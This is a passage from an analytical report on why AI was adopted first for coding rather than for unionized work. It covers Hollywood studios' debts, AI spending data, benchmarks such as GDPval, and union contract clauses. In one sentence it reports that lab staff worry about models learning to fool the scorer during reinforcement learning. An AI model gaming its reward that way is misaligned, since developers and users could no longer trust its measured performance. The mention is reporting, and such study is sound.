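The studios were also short of money for reasons unrelated to the strikes. According to Thoelcke's *Hollywood Is Blaming AI for Its Job Losses* (2026), Warner Bros. Discovery was losing American pay-television subscribers at a rate of 9 percent in mid-2025. Viewers were spending more of their time on YouTube and TikTok. Film employment in Los Angeles had peaked before the writers walked out, so the strikes can't have started the decline there, though they probably made it worse.

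Skydance, the company that David Ellison formed by combining Paramount and Warner, needs savings most urgently. It bought Warner for $111 billion in October 2026, and the deal left it with $87 billion of debt. In November it told shareholders that it would save at least $6 billion a year within three years. Lang (2026) breaks down the plan in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*.

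| | Yearly savings | How |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Merging departments, cutting duplicate jobs and office space, AI for administration |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging streaming and computer systems, combining teams, AI coding tools |
| Outside suppliers | $1.4 billion | Fewer vendors, cheaper contracts |
| Marketing | $1.0 billion | Combined campaigns, less promotion |

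AI appears in the first two rows, which total $3.6 billion, but Skydance has not said how much of those savings depends on AI. Much of the total must come from merging duplicate businesses, and the company could merge most of them without AI. C21Media's *Skydance lays out $6bn savings plan* lists two streaming services, two cable portfolios and two studio groups among the businesses it is combining.

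The plan doesn't involve writers' or actors' work. Ellison expects AI to make filming faster and cheaper, but he indicated that the company's forecasts don't yet include those savings. He also said that AI "will never be a replacement" for artists. The company could still come under pressure to cut film production costs later. If Skydance put the whole $6 billion toward its debt every year, paying it off would take more than 14 years, even without interest. The experts Manfredi (2026) consulted for *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?* doubt that the company can meet its targets without further cuts or selling parts of the business.

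The strikes raised labor costs only a little compared with these sums. The Writers Guild valued its 2023 contract at $233 million a year across all the companies that signed it, which is less than 4 percent of what Skydance alone wants to save. The actors' contract presumably cost more, and neither figure includes what the studios lost during the shutdowns. Still, a company trying to save $6 billion a year would be looking at AI even if its writers had never struck.

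Debt doesn't explain Netflix's purchase of InterPositive, though. Netflix bought it just after giving up its own bid for Warner's studios and streaming business, and Warner owed Netflix a $2.8 billion fee for ending their agreement. InterPositive can cost at most about a fifth of that fee. Netflix could easily afford the largest known purchase of filmmaking AI, while heavily indebted Skydance has so far emphasized office work and software.

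Better technology explains the timing more convincingly than either debt or the strikes. Fear of another stoppage should have been greatest in 2024, when the last one was recent and the next contracts were still two years away. But that year's Lionsgate deal struggled, and the bigger commitments came in 2026, after studios had seen AI save time on real productions. Some of that delay could be the time it takes to develop a tool, so the timing is only suggestive.

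### Separating the strikes from everything else

Announcements, job counts and cost plans can't isolate the effect of the strikes on studios' AI spending, because video models improved and television revenue fell in the same years. Comparing American studios with companies in other industries wouldn't help much either, since few of those companies make films.

A better comparison would be between Netflix's American and foreign productions. The American ones use writers and actors under the union contracts, and most of the foreign ones don't. If the contracts pushed AI spending away from scripts and performances, that spending should have shifted much more in the American productions than in the foreign ones after 2023. If better AI models were responsible, it should have shifted similarly in both groups.

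Netflix's two best-known early uses of AI were in Japan and Argentina, for backgrounds and effects. Like Hyundai with its robots in Georgia, Netflix may have preferred to try the technology where the unions it bargains with at home have no contract, although the American writers' and actors' contracts would have allowed it to automate these tasks anyway.

Studios are unlikely to publish their AI spending by task and country, but their job advertisements are public and usually describe the work. A researcher could sort several years of these advertisements by task and compare those posted before May 2023 with those posted after the contracts took effect.

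## Which AI capabilities were funded and deployed first

The Hollywood studios bought AI mainly for work that the striking unions didn't do, but a few companies in one industry are weak evidence about the economy as a whole. The order in which AI reaches different jobs should depend on why employers want it. Employers worried about stoppages should want it first for work like driving, where a strike by a few people can idle many others. Employers trying to escape a union premium should start with heavily unionized jobs, and employers short of workers should start with the jobs they can't fill.

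Coding came first, and it fits none of these explanations well. Programmers are highly paid and rarely join unions or strike. They also became easier to hire after 2022, just before companies began to spend heavily on AI that writes code.

### What companies bought

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives Menlo's figures for tools that serve a particular department. Companies spent $4 billion on coding tools, about seven times as much as in 2024 and 55 percent of the departmental total. They spent $730 million on tools for IT operations, $660 million on tools for marketing and $630 million on tools for customer success (looking after existing customers).

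Another investment firm, a16z, also puts coding far ahead, with customer support and search next. Both firms own stakes in AI companies. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four published estimates of the 2025 market, which range from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.48 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. The ranking is more reliable than the totals, because coding would still be well ahead of the next category even if Menlo had overstated it by a factor of two.

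Usage data show the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that tasks from computer and mathematical jobs made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that these jobs accounted for roughly 30 percent of Claude's use but 4 percent of American employment, while work such as transportation and construction was underrepresented. Some coding had moved from the website to Claude Code, a tool that can write and run programs with little supervision. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these figures probably overstate coding's share of all AI use.

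It is hard to say how much of this is automation, because the same task can complement labor in one product and replace it in another. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

### Customer service

Customer service seems a better fit for an explanation based on labor costs, because it employs millions of people and companies had already spent decades making it cheaper with phone menus and foreign call centers. Good service is also harder to verify than working code. A company can count how many customers call back, but those who don't may have given up rather than had their problem solved.

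Klarna, a Swedish payments company, signed a collective agreement in November 2023 to avert a strike by its Swedish staff. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. But the agents mostly worked for outside contractors and weren't part of the dispute, so the assistant didn't protect Klarna against a strike by its own staff. In 2025 the company began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality.

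### Driving and warehouse work

Investors funded self-driving cars long before they funded language models. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, raised $5.6 billion in a single round in October 2024. The maker of the coding tool Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, and Sierra, which sells customer service agents, raised $350 million in September 2025. Self-driving was funded early but deployed late, so AI capabilities were not all deployed in the order they were funded.

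A driving system has to handle rare events in which a mistake can kill somebody, and developers can test that only so far in simulation. The Teamsters, the main truckers' union, don't seem to have caused the delay in self-driving trucks. Mills Rodrigo (2025) recounts in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that the union twice got California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human driver aboard self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it both times. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill.

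Warehouse robots were also deployed early. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, ten years before workers at one of its American warehouses first voted for a union. Kiva's robots carried shelves to workers, who still picked the goods by hand. Amazon's warehouses were very large and had very high staff turnover, so it had good reason to reduce walking whether or not it expected workers to unionize.

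The table compares the four kinds of work. The wage bills are rough estimates calculated from federal data on job numbers and average pay in 2024, and the last three rows are judgments.

| | Coding | Customer service | Driving | Warehouse work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or robots in use by 2025 | Largest business use of AI | Common, well behind coding | Robotaxis in some cities, few trucks | Robots move goods, people do most picking |
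| Union coverage | Low | Fairly low | Higher, especially in parcel delivery | Mixed, low at Amazon |
| Recent strikes | *New York Times*, 2024 | AT&T, 2024 | Amazon deliveries, 2024 | A few Amazon sites, 2024 |
| Yearly wage bill | $240 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion (heavy trucks) | $200 billion, including shop stockers |
| Hiring | Hard until 2022, then easier | High turnover | High turnover, disputed shortage | Very high turnover |
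| Training data | Huge public supply | Companies' private records | Must be recorded on roads | Scarce for handling objects |
| Checking the output | Run the program | Partly, from complaints and repeat calls | Slow and dangerous | Easy to see, slow to repeat |

The availability of training data and the ease of checking output fit the order of deployment best. Ranking work by its total wage bill correctly puts coding first but wrongly puts warehouse work second. Hiring difficulty fits badly, since spending on coding tools rose sevenfold when programmers were no longer scarce. Scarcity may have helped start the work, though, because GitHub released its first AI coding assistant in 2021, when companies were struggling to hire. A conflict account predicts that heavily unionized work would come first, but the order was roughly the reverse.

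Four kinds of work are too few to separate these factors properly. Work done on a computer leaves plenty of data, is easier to test, and happens to have few unions, so these factors are correlated. Mathematics helps a little, because AI laboratories trained models on math problems at the same time as on code, although very few people earn a living by solving them. Neither wages nor unions can explain that choice, but answers to math problems are easy to check.

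### Why the laboratories started with code

Checking matters so much because laboratories now train models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. For code, another program can run the model's work and check in seconds whether it passes. OpenAI's o1, which started this wave of training, learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers, according to the research group Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that the method worked best in such areas and that models struggled to improve elsewhere.

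Scoring office work is much more expensive than running software tests, which cost very little. When OpenAI tested models on professional tasks, an expert needed more than an hour on average to compare one pair of results, and two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. At $50 an hour, a million such comparisons would cost more than $50 million.

For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that supply them with practice tasks. Math and coding tasks came first. By the time of the interviews, growth was in office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and finding records in sales software. Many interviewees worried about models learning to fool the scorer, a bigger danger when a task has no clear test.

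The amount of money involved is unclear. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's yearly spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars, likely to grow three to five times into 2026, which would still be far less than $1 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a budget under discussion and the second covers only two kinds of environment.

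AI laboratories also employ some of the scarcest and best-paid programmers in the world, and a model that writes code helps them build the next model. Their engineers can quickly judge whether the code is good. Labor scarcity, even without a labor dispute, might explain coding's priority nearly as well as the ease of testing code does.

### Who faces the strike

The mill owners asked Richard Roberts for a machine to replace one kind of worker, whereas an AI laboratory sells one model to all its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of about 5 percent each. Nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google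 and Microsoft, so another company stands between Anthropic and many of its buyers.

If one of those five customers faced a strike in its call centers, Anthropic would gain little by training a model to end it, and the strike would probably be over before the model was ready. But the customer could immediately buy more access to an existing model. Labor conflict should therefore affect who adopts AI, and when, more than what the laboratories invent. A dispute across a whole industry could still give a developer reason to train a model for it, and a company like Hyundai, which owns the maker of its robots, is in much the same position as the mill owners were.

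AI is also easier to abandon than cranes or looms were. A firm that pays for AI by the month sinks very little into it beyond the effort of setting it up, so hold-up should discourage AI subscriptions much less than it discourages dock cranes. Park and colleagues nevertheless found unionized firms more cautious about AI, so if unions do slow adoption, they probably do it some other way.

### Targets chosen by their wages

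Some developers do choose targets by looking at wages. The clearest example is *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60 percent of the tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work, and these tasks took an expert seven hours on average to complete.

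OpenAI selected the occupations in GDPval by wages but did not weight them that way. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) points out that the public set has five tasks for every occupation, so one with a wage bill of $200 billion counts no more than one with $20 billion. GDPval also leaves out manual work and work that requires people to communicate with each other, which excludes much of what unionized workers do. OpenAI gives practical reasons for these limits, mainly that the first version covers self-contained work on a computer.

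Other benchmarks are also built around economically valuable work. *UpBench* (2025) describes one from the company Mercor that uses tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses real freelance projects, so each task has a finished result and a price that somebody paid. Freelancers can rarely bargain through a union, but their work seems to have been chosen because it provided usable data. *JobBench* (2026) criticizes tests built around economic value for "telling a replacement story".

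Most tests of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, don't follow wages. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 43 benchmarks to the government's list of American occupations. People checked a sample of 90 examples, with about 90 percent agreement. Programming dominated the benchmarks, although computer and mathematical work accounted for only 7.6 percent of employment by their count (higher than Anthropic's 4 percent).

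| Field | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

All three fields pay well, and a developer aiming at the largest wage bill would hardly leave out management. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers favored tasks that were easy to describe and to check. The skills that benchmarks tested were narrow too. Two of them, getting information and working with computers, dominated the tests but represented about 5.5 percent of employment, while dealing with other people barely appeared. (The paper says the two skills cover less than 5 percent, but its own figures of 3.1 and 2.4 add up to more.)

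Benchmarks are an imperfect record of what companies want to build. Much of the laboratories' training is private, and a16z lists law among the industries most eager to adopt AI, although law makes up only 0.3 percent of the benchmark examples. The study also counts examples rather than benchmarks, so one very large programming benchmark could outweigh several small ones, though the researchers limited this by sampling from the large ones.

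### The total wage bill as a market

Startups and laboratories cite much larger figures when they raise money. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, with the stated aim of enabling "the full automation of the economy". They described the market as everything workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

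Anthropic planned to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026). It reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do. The investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that, for products that replace human work from start to finish, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The analyst Fred Hickey called the number absurd because the American economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualized sales were more than $65 billion, or roughly 0.2 percent of the market it claimed.

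These numbers are good evidence that investors expect AI to earn money by doing work that people now do for wages. They don't help predict which capabilities would be funded and deployed first, because the total includes every paid job.

Labor conflict could affect investors' calculations indirectly, because union premiums raise the wage bill, but the effect is small in the United States. The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* reports that unions covered 11.2 percent of workers that year, and that a covered worker earned 12.8 percent more than a similar worker without union coverage. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 percent, or some $250 billion of Mechanize's $18 trillion. The institute argues that unions also raise pay at other firms, which would increase this figure, but the spillover would have to be enormous for union pay to be a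 main attraction for investors.

### Whether investors fear future unions

A defender of the conflict account could answer that investors look ahead. Programmers have little union power now, but they might organize later, and a company that can write software without them would avoid that risk.

In computer and mathematical jobs, there is no visible union pay premium for employers to avoid by automating. Median weekly pay in 2024 was $1,680 for union members and $1,963 for non-union workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Among all workers in 2025, union members earned more, with a median of $1,404 a week compared with $1,174 for non-union workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Neither comparison adjusts for the kind of employer or the worker's experience. Unionized programmers may, for example, be more likely to work for governments that pay less.

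Non-union programmers earn about $102,000 a year. If an investor sees a one-in-ten chance that a union will raise their pay by the average premium of 12.8 percent, the expected cost is about $1,300 a year per programmer. An AI tool that saves a tenth of a programmer's time is worth around $10,000 a year, even if the programmers never unionize. Fear of a future union might slightly raise what investors will pay, but it can't explain why they started with code.

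The argument is stronger for individual bargaining power. In 2021 a good programmer could often get a raise by threatening to quit, and some of that pay was probably worker rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of why firms automate jobs with high rents doesn't require a union. An employer that had spent years competing for programmers might well welcome needing fewer of them. But programmers' bargaining power came from scarcity rather than a collective dispute, and it had already weakened by the time spending on coding tools took off.

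### Whether unorganized work goes first

The opposite prediction, that employers automate unorganized work first because nobody there can object, fits the table much better than a theory based on strikes. Programmers had no contract clause to invoke when their employers bought AI, whereas Hollywood's writers had one by the end of 2023. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment* puts union coverage in 2024 at 4.9 percent for web developers (from a survey sample of only 38) and 5.9 percent for computer support specialists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union affiliation of employed wage and salary workers by occupation and industry* puts it at 11.1 percent for all workers.

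Management fits this theory poorly. American labor law gives managers no protected right to form a union, and their work is mostly digital and costs employers a great deal, so under this theory it should have been among the first to be automated. Yet in Anthropic's June report, management accounted for 4 percent of Claude sessions and 7 percent of employment, and it barely appears in the agent benchmarks. This must be partly because management work is hard to check. Managers also decide what to buy, so they have a kind of veto even without a union. The theory can explain this if "nobody can object" includes objections from the people who sign the contract, but then it is no longer a theory about organized labor.

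In 2025, the trucking company Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas, where unions are weak. Weak unions may have contributed to the choice of Texas, but the state also has permissive rules, long highways and little snow, which would have attracted a developer anyway.

A fairer test would keep the task the same and vary only whether the workers have a union. For example, researchers could compare the share of calls that AI handles from start to finish at telephone companies with unionized call centers and at rivals without them. Comparing government offices with private ones would be less reliable because governments buy most software slowly, with or without a union, even though union coverage differs widely between the two sectors (36.4 percent of public workers and 6.8 percent of private ones in 2025).

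### How much work AI clauses cover

Hollywood's AI terms are unusual, and nobody has counted how many American workers have anything similar. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that 38 percent said their contract had at least one clause on tools such as cameras that watch truck drivers, software that tracks keystrokes, and systems that set schedules or assign work.

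About 10 percent of American workers belonged to a union in 2025, so the 38 percent of members who reported such a clause make up just under 4 percent of all workers. More than 40 percent of the members surveyed didn't know what their contract said. If all of them had such a clause, the figure would rise to about 8 percent. Both calculations generously assume that members described their contracts correctly, though many had never seen them negotiated.

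These clauses mostly don't affect the decision to automate. The most common kind requires the employer to tell workers before using a monitoring tool. Giving notice costs almost nothing, so under the decision rule, a machine that was cheaper than the worker is still cheaper. Article 72 of the writers' contract does remove the saving, but the survey didn't cover clauses of that sort. A contract could have strong rules on monitoring and none on replacement, or the reverse.

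The clauses were most common in finance, information, construction, the Postal Service, transportation and protective services, and least common in education and retail. The industries where they were most common weren't those where workers in general reported the most automated monitoring and management. In an earlier survey, union members reported more monitoring than other workers, but that could be because their contracts require employers to tell them about it.

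Unions have also chosen different ways to respond to AI, so counting contract clauses misses much of their response. The Teamsters have sought laws against driverless trucks. The American Federation of Teachers took a combined $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The electricians' union expects the industry's demand for power to bring its members work. Mills Rodrigo lists the East Coast dockworkers among the unions that have said little about AI, yet their contract bars fully automated terminals, whatever software runs them. This is one of the strongest limits on automation in any American contract, and a search for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss it.
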